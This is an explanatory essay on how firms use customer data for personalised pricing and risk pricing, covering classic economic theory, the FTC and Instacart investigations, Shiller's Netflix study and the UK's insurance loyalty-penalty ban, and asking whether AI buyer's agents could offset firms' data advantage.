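# Firms' data advantage in pricing, and whether AI buyer's agents can offset it

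## What buyers and sellers know, and how it affects price

Economists call information asymmetric when one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. This is common in trade. A jeweller, for example, knows more about the stone than the couple choosing a ring. In consumer markets the balance has moved towards firms, which keep records of what people browse, buy and owe, and use statistical models to estimate how much each customer will pay and how much each will cost the firm. Most customers see one offer at a time and cannot tell how the firm arrived at it. Legislators have begun to respond with new laws, and software companies with AI systems that shop for customers. The arguments about both responses rely on a few economic ideas, most of which are older than the web.

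### When the seller knows the product better

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the best-known account of asymmetric information. A lemon is American slang for a bad car. Nobody who buys a new car knows whether it is a lemon, but after driving it for some months, the owner has a good idea. Buyers of used cars still can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects the average car on offer. Owners of better-than-average cars would get less than their cars are worth, so they tend to keep them. Lemons then make up more of the cars for sale, buyers lower what they will pay, and more owners decide not to sell.

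Akerlof also describes a case in which the market disappears altogether. Suppose that used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with equal numbers at every value, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, more owners drop out, and the average car on offer is worth $375 to its owner and about $563 to a buyer. No cars sell at any price, because the average car on offer is always worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer.

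If buyers and sellers had both known the quality of each car, all the cars would have sold (to buyers with enough money), at an average gain of $500 a car. They would also have sold if both sides had known only the average quality, since an owner who values the average car at $1,000 would accept $1,200 from a buyer who values it at $1,500. The cars go unsold because owners know more than buyers. This hurts owners of good cars too, because they would gladly share what they know but cannot make a stranger believe it. Akerlof notes that someone able to judge cars and guarantee them, whom he calls a merchant, could earn up to the difference between the two sides' valuations.

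### What a firm may know about its customer

Akerlof's sellers know more than buyers about the car, whereas a firm with good data has an advantage in knowing about the customer, which has quite different effects. The firm may know more than the customer would like about their willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy. It may also have a better estimate than the customer does of their expected cost to the firm, such as the claims a driver will make or the chance that a borrower will default. (In Akerlof's own insurance example, by contrast, applicants knew their health better than the company did.) And the firm may know far more about the range of offers on the market, because a retailer can watch its rivals' prices all day and most shoppers don't have time to.

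How we should judge a price depends heavily on whether the firm bases it on cost or on the buyer's willingness to pay. Writers on railway rates argued over this a century ago. Arthur Pigou set out the two positions in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) as the "cost of service principle" and the "value of service principle". A railway that charges by cost will charge more for strawberries because they need refrigeration, fast trains and extra handling at both ends. A railway that charges by value will charge more for copper than for coal, even where the two cost the same to move, because owners of more valuable cargo will generally pay more to move it.

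Search costs are the time, money and trouble it takes to find out what other sellers charge. George Stigler, whose 1961 paper founded the study of these costs, later recalled that economists had almost always assumed that buyers knew every price, which implied that a commodity could have only one price (Stigler 1984). Prices for the same thing differ across sellers in almost every market. They differ a little for IBM shares, more for new cars, and still more for workers' wages. Stigler proposed treating the gathering of prices as an investment. People will search more when they spend more on the good, when prices are more widely spread, and when they are regular customers rather than tourists.

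Suppose hotels in a town charge between $100 and $200 for similar rooms, with prices spread evenly across that range. A traveller who gets one quote can expect to pay $150. The cheaper of two quotes will average about $133, and the cheapest of three $125. If getting each quote takes $10 worth of time, a sensible traveller will stop at two, because the third would save only about $8 on average. Such travellers will usually miss the cheapest rooms in town, so the more expensive hotels can stay in business even when all their customers search sensibly.

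### Three degrees of price discrimination

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. Someone who would have paid $30 for a product and bought it for $20 has a surplus of $10. Sellers can use price discrimination, which means charging different prices for reasons other than cost, to try to capture that $10.

Pigou divided price discrimination into three degrees. In first-degree, or perfect, price discrimination, the seller charges exactly the buyer's willingness to pay for every unit, leaving no consumer surplus. In Pigou's version of second-degree discrimination, the seller sets several prices, and each unit sells at the highest one its buyer would accept. Economists now mostly use the term for menus of options among which customers sort themselves. Slides for a course on MIT OpenCourseWare give phone plans, health insurance contracts and types of gasoline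 as examples. In third-degree discrimination, the seller sets a separate price for each group it can recognise by an outward mark, such as age or student status. Pigou mentions London shopkeepers who charged customers with "good addresses" differently from the rest.

Price discrimination fails if customers can get round it. Those who pay the lower price must not be able to resell to those who would pay more, which is why Pigou's examples rely on doctors, barristers and railways, whose services can't be resold. The mark that sellers use to sort customers must also be hard to gain or lose. Rich patients won't make themselves poor to get a lower fee from a doctor. But if a railway charged one fare to passengers carrying pencils and another to passengers without, Pigou points out, everyone would immediately switch to qualify for the lower fare and the railway would gain nothing.

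Pigou thought that only the third degree occurred in real life. A seller could in principle reach the first by bargaining separately with every customer, but that "would involve enormous cost and trouble", would tempt the seller's own staff to take bribes, and would be so open to abuse that the state could hardly permit it. Public opinion also pushed firms towards general rules and published tariffs. Software has since greatly reduced the cost and trouble, but it has done less to weaken the pressure of public opinion. Pigou also saw that third-degree discrimination comes closer to first-degree as a seller divides customers into more groups. Prices set from personal data fall somewhere between the two, and never quite reach the first degree because no firm knows exactly what a customer would pay.

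### Eighteen buyers

The extreme case still matters because much of the later argument depends on it. In this example, one seller offers a product that costs nothing to make. Eighteen people might each buy one: six value it at $10, six at $20 and six at $30.

| Seller's policy | Buyers served | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price of $10 | 18 | $180 | $180 | $360 |
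| Uniform price of $20 | 12 | $240 | $60 | $300 |
| Uniform price of $30 | 6 | $180 | $0 | $180 |
| Perfect price discrimination | 18 | $360 | $0 | $360 |

A seller who must offer everyone the same price will choose $20. Twelve people buy, and the six who value the product at $30 keep $10 each. The six who value it at $10 go without, even though supplying them would cost nothing. If the seller can see each person's valuation and charge it, everyone buys and profit rises by $120. Of that increase, $60 is new value from sales to the six people who previously went without, and $60 is what the people at $30 previously kept.

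Total surplus has therefore risen from $300 to $360, but buyers have lost all of theirs. Even the six new buyers gain no surplus, since each pays exactly what the product is worth to them. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether a market should be judged by total surplus or by buyers' surplus, which is not a question of arithmetic. Serving everyone does not require price discrimination, however. As the table's top row shows, a uniform price of $10 would also produce $360 and leave buyers half of it, but no profit-seeking monopolist would choose that price when $20 earns more.

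The pattern does not depend on the particular numbers. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) work through a similar example with five valuations, and again a seller with perfect knowledge removes all the waste of a uniform price and keeps all the gain. They also prove that partial knowledge can lead to very different results, some better for consumers than a uniform price.

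Two assumptions are more doubtful than the rest. The first is that buyers accept any price that does not leave them worse off. Pigou defended this by arguing that a single customer's purchase matters so little to a large seller that holding out for a concession is useless. The second is that buyers have no other seller to turn to. If a buyer who values the product at $30 learns that another shop sells an equally good one for $18, that buyer will pay at most $18 at the first shop, and a seller who still asks $30 loses the sale. A firm's ability to use what it knows about a customer therefore depends on what the customer knows about other firms.

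### Personalised prices, dynamic prices and steering

Personalised pricing means setting a price or a discount for a person or a narrow group based on data about them. It is also called surveillance pricing, and the choice of term is partly political. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used "surveillance pricing" in July 2024, when it ordered several companies to hand over information about their pricing tools. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson used "personalized pricing" in his *Dissenting Statement* (2025) that January, when he objected to the early release of the staff's findings. Novak (2026) explains in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* that the two terms mean the same practice, and that people who want a neutral term prefer "personalized pricing".

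Under dynamic pricing, the price changes over time with demand, supply or stock, but is the same for everyone at any given moment. For example, bottled water may cost more on a hot afternoon, and a taxi app may raise every fare when a concert ends. If two customers side by side are offered different prices for the same thing at the same moment, the difference is due to personalized pricing. A firm can use both kinds of pricing at once, in which case this test detects only the personalized part.

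Steering would pass that test, because the firm shows or recommends different products to different people while each product's price stays the same. An article in The Conversation describes two cases that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012. Staples, the office supplier, charged users different prices depending on their location, which is personalised pricing. Orbitz, a travel site, showed more expensive hotels to Mac users, which is steering. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues tested 16 sites for each practice separately in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*. The distinction matters because a Mac user who compared the price of one hotel with a friend's would have found no difference, but might still have paid more for the night because Orbitz showed them more expensive hotels.

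### Software on the buyer's side

A buyer's agent is software that searches, compares, negotiates, buys or cancels on a buyer's instructions. Its most obvious use is to cut search costs. In the earlier example of a town with rooms from $100 to $200, if software cuts the cost of a quote from $10 to 50 cents, the traveller does best to collect thirteen quotes instead of two, and the expected price falls from about $133 to about $107. This calculation assumes that the hotels leave their prices unchanged, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

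It also matters who makes the agent. The maker of an independent agent neither sells the goods nor takes payment from sellers. A platform agent is a shopping assistant run by a retailer, a marketplace or another firm that earns money from sellers. Both may be equally good at finding a room for $107, but their makers gain different things when the traveller books it.

Pigou raised much the same worry when a British royal commission on shipping rings, the cartels of shipping lines, proposed that the state encourage buyers to combine against a monopolistic seller. He replied that ordinary consumers are hardly ever able to combine. Middlemen can, but they "are not particularly concerned to fight for the consumers' interests", and goods that pass through two monopolies may cost shoppers more than goods that pass through one.

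There are four main views on what to do about firms' data advantage. Some would leave personalised prices alone, because they can bring in buyers whom a uniform price shuts out and because rival sellers limit what any firm can charge. Others would restrict the personal data that firms may use in setting prices. A third group would let firms keep their data but have AI agents search and bargain for buyers. A fourth would require sellers to publish machine-readable price data, meaning prices, fees and product attributes in a standard format that software can read without scraping web pages. A person can hold more than one of these views. An advocate of buyers' agents, for example, may well want the published data too.

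## How firms use data to set personal prices

Firms estimate a customer's willingness to pay from what the customer has done before and from how similar people have responded to different prices, because they can't observe it directly. The firm, or a company that sells it pricing software, collects data, varies prices to see how demand responds, fits a statistical model and works out the most profitable price. It then decides whether the customer will see a price, a coupon or a fee. Calculating the price from the estimates is simple, but getting estimates good enough to use is much harder, and it is harder still for outsiders to tell which firms are using them.

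### Collecting data and testing prices

Much of the data comes from customers' ordinary dealings with the firm, such as what they buy and return and which emails they open. The FTC's staff findings on companies that sell pricing tools (2025) describe how firms collect the rest. Code on a web page can record a visitor's IP address (which gives a rough location), device, browser and language. It can also record how far the visitor scrolls and whether they highlight a product's name with the mouse. Retailers can add records from loyalty schemes, booking systems and data brokers. Software then combines the data into one profile tied to a browser cookie or an email address.

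Firms guess at some of what goes into a shopper's profile. In two hypothetical examples from the FTC's staff, a firm might infer that a shopper who sorts products from lowest to highest price is short of money, or that one who picks fast delivery for infant formula is a rushed parent who won't object to the price.

A firm can't work out what to charge a customer from a profile alone. It also needs to know how people respond to different prices, and ordinary sales records can be misleading. A seaside hotel may charge $200 in August and $100 in February and still sell more rooms in August, because more people want to visit then. A careless analyst would conclude that high prices attract guests. The hotel can avoid this mistake by randomly quoting some visitors $100 and others $120. Any large difference in bookings is then probably due to the price.

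A firm can't learn what one customer will pay by testing prices on that customer alone. Shiller (2016), in *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data*, points out that the firm would have to make the same person several take-it-or-leave-it offers, and a customer who noticed would wait for the lowest. Firms instead learn from many customers. A model estimates how the chance of a purchase varies with price and customer profile, and the firm applies that estimate to the next customer with a similar profile.

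### Choosing the price

Write p for the price, c for the cost of supplying one more unit, and x for the data about the customer. The firm chooses the p that maximises its expected profit:

(p − c) × Pr(buy | p, x)

The first term is the profit on a sale, and the second is the estimated probability that someone with data x will buy at price p. A higher price raises the profit but lowers the probability of a sale.

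Suppose a pair of headphones costs a shop $20. Among people with Ada's profile, the chance of buying falls in a straight line from 100% at $0 to 0% at $120. Among people with Ben's profile, it reaches 0% at $60.

| Price | Chance Ada buys | Expected profit from Ada | Chance Ben buys | Expected profit from Ben | Expected profit from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 75% | $7.50 | 50% | $5.00 | $12.50 |
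| $40 | 67% | $13.33 | 33% | $6.67 | $20.00 |
| $50 | 58% | $17.50 | 17% | $5.00 | $22.50 |
| $60 | 50% | $20.00 | 0% | $0 | $20.00 |
| $70 | 42% | $20.83 | 0% | $0 | $20.83 |
| $80 | 33% | $20.00 | 0% | $0 | $20.00 |

If the shop must charge both the same amount, its best price is $50, and it expects to make $22.50. If it can charge them separately, it will charge Ada $70 and Ben $40 and expect to make $27.50, which is 22% more. Ada's price is then $20 higher than the single price, and Ben's is $10 lower. In this example, the shop expects to sell the same number of headphones as it would at $50, because Ben's chance of buying rises by as much as Ada's falls.

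The shop can charge Ben less while showing everyone the same price. It could list the headphones at $70 and send Ben a coupon for $30 off. It could also list them at $40, add a $30 service fee, and waive the fee for Ben. Coupons are attractive because they look like a favour. Shiller notes that firms often present personalised pricing as a customised coupon that is applied automatically at the checkout. In one of the FTC staff's examples, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to customers it seems to be losing. The regulars' price stays the same, but they pay more than the customers who use the codes.

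The shop can also use the same data to steer customers, putting a $70 model at the top of Ada's search results and a $40 model at the top of Ben's.

### How much browsing data adds: Shiller's Netflix study

The gain from personal pricing depends on how well the data distinguish customers who would pay more from those who would pay less. Shiller estimated this gain for Netflix as it was in 2006, when it rented out DVDs by post and charged every subscriber to a given plan the same price. The data covered 61,312 computer users and included their demographics and how often they had visited each of 4,788 websites. Shiller counted people as subscribers if they averaged more than two pages per visit to Netflix's site. By this measure, about 16% were subscribers, which was close to the true share.

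Among thousands of websites, some will seem to predict subscription by chance. To guard against this, Shiller used a method called LASSO, which drops variables that add little to the prediction, and then checked the model on 5,000 people whose data he had not used to build it. People who visited film sites such as IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes were more likely to subscribe, as were users of Amazon and Wikipedia.

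Netflix's prices had barely varied, so Shiller could not directly measure how subscribers would react to a change. Shiller inferred this by assuming that Netflix's existing prices maximised profit, then simulated the effect of setting a separate price for each person. In the published version, Shiller (2020) found that personal prices based on demographics alone would have raised profit by 0.25%, and those based on browsing histories by 12.99%. Demographics such as age and income predicted so poorly who wanted Netflix that a model using only them gave nobody more than a 50% chance of subscribing.

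The 2016 working paper, whose estimates are slightly higher (0.30% and 14.55%), also reports how much personalized prices would have varied. The median customer would have paid about 4% less than under Netflix's actual pricing. A customer at the 90th percentile would have paid about 4% more, one at the 99th about 17% more, and the customer charged the most about 63% more. Most people would have gained a few cents each, but a few would have lost much more, and total consumer surplus would have fallen by 1.79%. If Netflix had used the data only to offer discounts from its existing markup, its profit would still have risen by 3.69%.

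Netflix's profits were thin, so a profit gain of 13% or 14% would have been small relative to its revenue. By Shiller's accounting, it made about $65 million on revenue of $997 million, so an extra 14.55% would have been roughly $9 million, or about 1% of revenue. The gains are also simulated, and the simulation doesn't account for subscribers who might have cancelled after learning what others paid.

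Browsing data are also much harder for customers to game than the pencils in Pigou's example. If a store raises its price for people who bought at a high price before, customers who expect this will delay buying. But customers are unlikely to guess that reading Wikipedia raises the price they are offered for DVD rental, and even someone who knew would probably not change thousands of habits to save on one subscription.

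### Why firms fall short of perfect discrimination

Even a good model leaves most of the uncertainty about a customer's valuation in place. The shop's $70 price for Ada is the most profitable one for people who resemble her, whose valuations range from $0 to $120. At that price 58% of them don't buy, though most of those would have paid more than the $20 the headphones cost the shop. The data in the example raise the shop's average profit on a pair of customers like Ada and Ben only from $22.50 to $27.50. It would be $55 if the shop knew every customer's exact valuation.

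Labeling mistakes can turn the gain into a loss. If the model mixes up Ada and Ben, the shop sells to Ada at $40, prices Ben out at $70, and expects to earn only $13.33. If the model labels customers correctly less than about 65% of the time, charging $70 and $40 earns less than charging everyone $50. A careful shop that doubts its labels would set the two prices closer together, which also shrinks the gain.

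Resale and rival sellers also limit what the shop can charge Ada. Ben could buy two pairs at $40 and sell one to her. If Ada knows that another shop charges $50, a model with recent data will stop recommending $70.

Customers may also find out about personalised pricing and resent it. In a 1986 survey by Kahneman and colleagues, cited by Shiller, 91% of people considered it unfair. People may not act on such opinions when they shop, but *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) found that anger over prices can cost firms money. Anderson and Simester ran a randomised experiment with over 50,000 customers of a catalogue retailer. According to Time, some customers received a catalogue with discounts averaging 62%, while others received one with discounts averaging 34%. The researchers were most interested in people who had recently bought an item at a higher price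 and now saw it marked down.

Deeper discounts reduced orders from these customers by 14.8% over 28 months, according to a figure cited by Xie (2026) in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*. Time reports that 34% of those sent the deep discounts ordered nothing, compared with 27% of the rest. Average revenue from the affected customers fell by more than $90, and the retailer's total profit fell by about $155,000, Anderson and Simester write. The losses were largest among the best customers, who had bought most recently and paid the most, and extended to products unrelated to the discount.

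Customers who had recently paid a high price reacted most, which fits resentment better than the possibility that steep markdowns made the goods look shoddy. The researchers also found the same effect at a second firm after ruling out other explanations. A more serious limitation is that the experiment tested prices that fell over time, so nobody in it learned that a neighbour was paying less at the same moment. An earlier field test, reported in *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair* (Anderson and Simester, 2008), comes closer to that situation. It studied a mail-order firm that charged more for larger sizes of women's clothing. Women who needed those sizes reacted badly to the premium, and gross profit fell by 6% to 8%.

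The formula above leaves all this out because it counts only the profit on today's sale. Charging Ada and Ben separately earns the shop an extra $5. If Ada finds out and stays away the next time she would have shopped there, the shop loses about $21 of expected profit, more than it gains from four such pairs. So firms have good reason to avoid personalised pricing or to hide it. *Discreet Personalized Pricing*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, assumes that firms hesitate to personalise prices openly because they fear reprisals from customers and regulators. An absence of visible personal prices is therefore hard to interpret, since firms may be either avoiding the practice or hiding it.

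### What investigators have found

A firm may charge two people different prices for the same thing at the same moment because it is running a random test, offering a discount to a broad group such as new customers, or using a profile of the individual. Screenshots show the price gap but not the reason for it. Investigators can narrow down the reason by comparing accounts that differ in only one respect, and by comparing identical accounts to measure how much prices vary anyway. Few have managed this with real shoppers.

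FTC staff reviewed internal documents from Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey and the pricing-software firms Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS. Together these companies had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, hardware stores and online casinos. Some tools could produce a personalised price or discount from an estimate of the customer's price sensitivity. Several suppliers advertised revenue gains of 2% to 5%.

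It would be a mistake to read this as 250 firms charging individual prices. The tools ranged from ones that tailor offers to a single shopper to ones that use total sales of eggs to set a price for a whole group of stores. Most of the staff's examples are hypothetical, and they measured no prices. Some of the suppliers objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices at all. Ferguson, dissenting, seized on the staff's own admission that there was "much more work to do" on the effects on prices. What the documents establish is capability. (As FTC chairman in October 2026, Ferguson warned that firms which hide their use of personal data in pricing may be breaking the law, according to Broderick (2026), in *FTC warns retailers about AI-powered personalized pricing*.)

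Delta Air Lines became the best-known case largely because of its own remarks to investors. In July 2025 its president, Glen Hauenstein, said that software from Fetcherr, an Israeli pricing company, was helping to set about 3% of its domestic fares, and that the airline aimed for 20% by the end of the year. He had earlier spoken of a fare on a particular flight for "you, the individual". Three US senators wrote to ask whether Delta meant to charge each passenger the most they would pay. Delta replied in August that it had never used, tested or planned any fare that targets individuals with prices based on personal data, and that the software used aggregated data. If so, Delta was using dynamic pricing with better forecasts rather than personal pricing. Delta's denial is weak evidence, but its remarks to investors are not much stronger, and neither shows whether two passengers searching for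 the same seat at the same time would have seen different prices.

Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank that campaigns against corporate pricing power, collected actual prices from Instacart, a US grocery delivery company. Its report, *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), describes five tests run that September with Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, and the media group More Perfect Union. Volunteers joined a video call, chose the same shop for in-store pickup (or, for Target, gave the store's own address), put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time, and sent in screenshots. One group did this in a conference room about a mile from the shop, which ruled out location as a cause of price differences, and the results looked the same. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in usable data.

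About three quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The same basket at a Safeway in Seattle cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $123.93. Most shoppers fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices for every item.

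This is strong evidence that Instacart showed different people different prices, but not that the prices depended on who they were. The researchers compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and, for the Target tests, past use of Instacart, and found no statistically meaningful differences. Instacart said that it assigned customers to the tests at random and used no personal data. With fewer than 40 usable submissions per test on average, the researchers could have missed a weak link to income or age, but the results fit Instacart's account well. They also fit its marketing, which told retailers that small price changes across many stores would add up to valuable data. Instacart had bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments, in 2022. These tests are the second stage of the process described above, in which a firm varies prices at random to learn about demand, and the shoppers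 did not know about them.

Groundwork Collaborative also calculated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. A family would pay that much more only if it were always placed in the highest-priced group and compared with a family always placed in the lowest-priced one. If assignment is random and changes between tests, most of the difference should cancel out over a year of shopping.

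Even so, the investigation led Instacart to end the tests on December 22, 2025, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). But Instacart had told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide whom to offer discounts. Under the definition used here, such a discount is a personalised price, and one that Instacart acknowledges, unlike the shelf-price differences.

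The following spring, 174 volunteers checked dozens of Uber and Lyft routes in 18 states for Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*. On one Lyft route near Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices, and prices for a route in Austin ranged from $25 to $65, Moneywise reports. In Florida, one rider was quoted nearly $95 and another about $66 for the same trip on the same app. Some of the crossed-out "original" prices also seemed never to have been real, according to ClickOnDetroit (2026).

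Both companies deny that they set fares by who the rider is. Fox LA's *Same rides, different prices* (2026) reports that Lyft defended price differences caused by changes in demand. Timing matters more here than with groceries because a taxi fare can change from one minute to the next, and Consumer Reports (2026) says the volunteers checked prices "at roughly the same times". A $40 gap on one route is hard to explain by a few seconds' delay. But random tests, individual promotions or personal profiles could all produce it, and we can't tell which from the quotes alone.

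The strongest evidence that data-driven individual prices work on real customers comes from researchers with access to a firm, as in Dubé and Misra's field experiment. Other evidence mostly concerns discounts, which firms are willing to talk about. How common the practice is across the economy remains unknown. There appears to be no representative survey of firms or prices, and campaigners audit companies they already suspect, so their results can't be generalised to other firms. Tests that compare listed prices would also miss firms that personalise only their coupons.

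## How insurers and lenders use data to price risk

The headphones in the earlier example cost the shop $20 whoever bought them. But a motor policy costs the insurer more if the buyer is likely to crash, and a loan costs the lender more if the borrower is likely to default. So in insurance and credit, the same facts about a customer can change both the firm's expected costs and how much it can charge without losing the customer. Two people may pay different premiums because their risks differ, because the insurer's margins differ, or both, and someone who sees only the premiums can't tell which.

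### When customers know their own risk better

Economists traditionally assumed that customers knew more about their own risk than insurers did. If an insurer charges everyone a premium based on average risk, the insurance is a better deal for people who expect to claim, so they are more likely to buy it. This is adverse selection, the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market, except that in insurance the buyer has the private information rather than the seller. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) works out how competing insurers would respond if people knew their own chance of an accident but insurers could not tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones.

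Suppose every driver has $20,000 and would lose $10,000 in an accident. Low-risk drivers have a 5% chance of an accident and high-risk drivers have a 20% chance, so full cover costs an insurer an average of $500 for a low-risk driver and $2,000 for a high-risk one. If the insurer offers full cover for $500, everyone takes it and the insurer loses money. It can instead offer two policies and let drivers sort themselves. One gives full cover for $2,000. The other charges the low-risk rate but covers too little of the loss to tempt high-risk drivers. Under a standard assumption about how much people dislike risk (logarithmic utility), the second policy can pay out only about $2,180, or 22% of the loss, for a premium of about $109.

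Only low-risk drivers lose from this arrangement. They would pay $500 for full cover but can't prove that they are low-risk. High-risk drivers gain nothing, because they would pay $2,000 even if they were the only customers. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if high-risk people admitted to being high-risk, others would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

A single policy for everyone can't last in this model. A rival could offer slightly less cover at a lower price, which would draw away only the low-risk drivers and leave the first insurer with losses. The pair of policies also fails if fewer than about 9% of the drivers in the example are high-risk, because a shared policy would then be cheap enough to attract both groups. A rival could undercut that shared policy in the same way, so the market would have no equilibrium. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko show in *Characterization,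 Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* that an equilibrium always exists if firms and customers can choose what to disclose.

### When the insurer knows the risk better

Drivers know whether they speed, but few know how much speeding adds to their expected claims, which an insurer can estimate from millions of records. In *Inverse selection*, Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026) model a health insurer with this advantage. Customers know one thing about themselves, such as whether they have unhealthy habits. Neither side knows whether a particular customer also has a physical vulnerability, but the insurer knows how often the habits and the vulnerability occur together.

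This can matter a lot. Suppose half of all customers have unhealthy habits and half have the vulnerability. Expected claims are $1,000 for people with neither, $2,000 for those with only the habits, $4,000 for those with only the vulnerability and $5,000 for those with both.

| Vulnerable among those with unhealthy habits | Vulnerable among those with healthy habits | Expected claims, unhealthy habits | Expected claims, healthy habits |
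|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | One third | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| One third | Two thirds | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| None | All | $2,000 | $4,000 |

Customers who know their own habits but not which row is true can't tell whether they are good or bad risks. A monopoly insurer does best in the middle row, where customers can't use knowledge of their habits to judge their risk. It can sell everyone full cover at the most they will pay, without using partial cover to sort them by risk.

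The insurer would therefore like customers to believe in the middle row, whichever row is true. But if it tailors its policies to the true row, a customer who reasons well can infer the row from the policies on offer. The insurer does best by offering one policy across a range of cases that average out to the middle row, and openly tailoring its policies in the rest. Its profits rise substantially if customers can't make such inferences. In the extreme case, customers believe whatever the insurer tells them, and it sells generous, expensive cover to the people least likely to claim and little cover to those most likely to.

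Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the insurer can commit to what it will reveal. In later work, they find that the insurer gains much less without this commitment, but only if customers reason perfectly. Competition from insurers that lack the data raises both customers' surplus and total surplus. Forcing the insurer to publish its statistics also helps customers, but lowers total surplus.

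*Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) finds that an insurer gains nothing from investigating a person if the premium reveals what the insurer has found out, so it won't pay for the information. In the model by Brunnermeier and colleagues, by contrast, the data raise profits even when customers reason perfectly, because the insurer can offer one policy across a range of cases without revealing which is true. Real insurers have reason to collect more data. KeAi's *Big data and LASSO improve health insurance risk prediction* (2026) describes a study of critical illness policies in China which found that outside data improved predictions of risk, using the same kind of variable selection as Shiller's Netflix study.

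### How an insurer builds a premium

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined the pricing models of home and motor insurers. Its *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) divides the premium before tax into expected claims, the firm's expenses and a margin. Firms typically used one set of models to estimate risk and another to choose the margin, and only one firm in the sample applied the same margin to all its business.

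Insurers set their margin using models that estimate how likely a customer is to buy, to renew at a given price, or to take extras such as breakdown cover. Adjusting the margin based on these estimates is called price optimisation. Firms' pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 factors. Some, such as age or having a smoke detector, also helped to predict claims. Others, such as the customer's web browser or the time of day, had no obvious link to risk.

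Suppose Fiona and George are equally safe drivers. Each has expected claims of £300 and costs the insurer £80 in expenses, so the insurer breaks even at £380. Fiona compares quotes every year and George rarely does.

| Renewal price | Margin | Chance Fiona renews | Expected profit from Fiona | Chance George renews | Expected profit from George |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £420 | £40 | 80% | £32 | 95% | £38 |
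| £460 | £80 | 35% | £28 | 90% | £72 |
| £500 | £120 | 10% | £12 | 85% | £102 |

The insurer makes the most profit by charging Fiona £420 and George £500. The calculation is the same as for the headphones, but the result is harder for George to spot because an £80 difference in a motor premium could easily be due to risk.

### The loyalty penalty and the UK's ban

Most of the insurers in the FCA's sample raised the margin each time a customer renewed, a practice known as price walking. They attracted new customers with low prices, sometimes below cost, and recovered the loss later. For a typical risk, new customers paid £285 for motor insurance and customers of more than five years paid £370, according to FCA figures in LBC's *How big are the loyalty penalties paid by home and motor insurance*. The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2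 billion, or about £200 each, by paying the average price for their risk. In its consumer research, one in three people who paid high prices showed some sign of vulnerability, such as low financial resilience.

The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021) set out a ban, effective January 1, 2022, on charging customers more to renew a home or motor policy than an equivalent new customer would pay. If an insurer would quote a new customer £420, it can't charge an equivalent existing customer £500 to renew. Insurers may still price by risk, and they don't have to earn the same margin on every new customer.

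In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) estimated for the FCA how the ban on price walking affected premiums. They compared policies that had been more and less exposed to price walking, before and after the ban, so that inflation would not distort the result. They estimated that the rules lowered motor premiums by an average of £6.63 per policy, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years this would save drivers about £1.6 billion, less than the £2.5 billion the FCA had forecast. They found no statistically significant effect on average home insurance premiums, perhaps because the ten largest insurers hold about 80% of that market, compared with 65% in motor.

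The price gap between new and existing customers changed much more than the average price. In home insurance, renewing customers had paid £95 more than new ones, and the difference fell to £49. In motor insurance, new customers had paid £21 more than existing ones, and the difference rose to £109. Chan and colleagues regard the wider motor gap as a success, since renewing drivers are safer on average and had been paying too much for their risk.

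The average saving of £6.63 is small compared with the £85 loyalty penalty the FCA had earlier found. Much of the ban's effect was probably to move costs from loyal customers to new ones. People who switched every year lost their introductory discounts, as Which?'s *Are you still paying the 'loyalty penalty' for insurance?* points out. The evaluators had data on policies but not on people's circumstances, so they could not tell whether the customers who gained were mostly vulnerable people or wealthy ones who had never bothered to shop around.

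Insurers can also try to get round the rule. In "brand cycling", a firm prices one brand low to attract customers, raises its prices for everyone once the brand is large, and starts again with another brand. Or a firm can relabel its existing policy "Gold" and sell newcomers a cheaper "Bronze" one. The comparison site Go.Compare reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies almost tripled after the ban. But household budgets were tight at the time, so demand for cheap cover may explain some of the growth.

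### Tracking how people drive

Telematics schemes record how, when and where someone drives, using a phone app, a device in the car or the car itself. They let safe drivers prove that they are safe, which they cannot do in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model. Consumers' Checkbook reports discounts of up to 30% or 40% for drivers the insurer judges safe, and none for those it judges high-risk.

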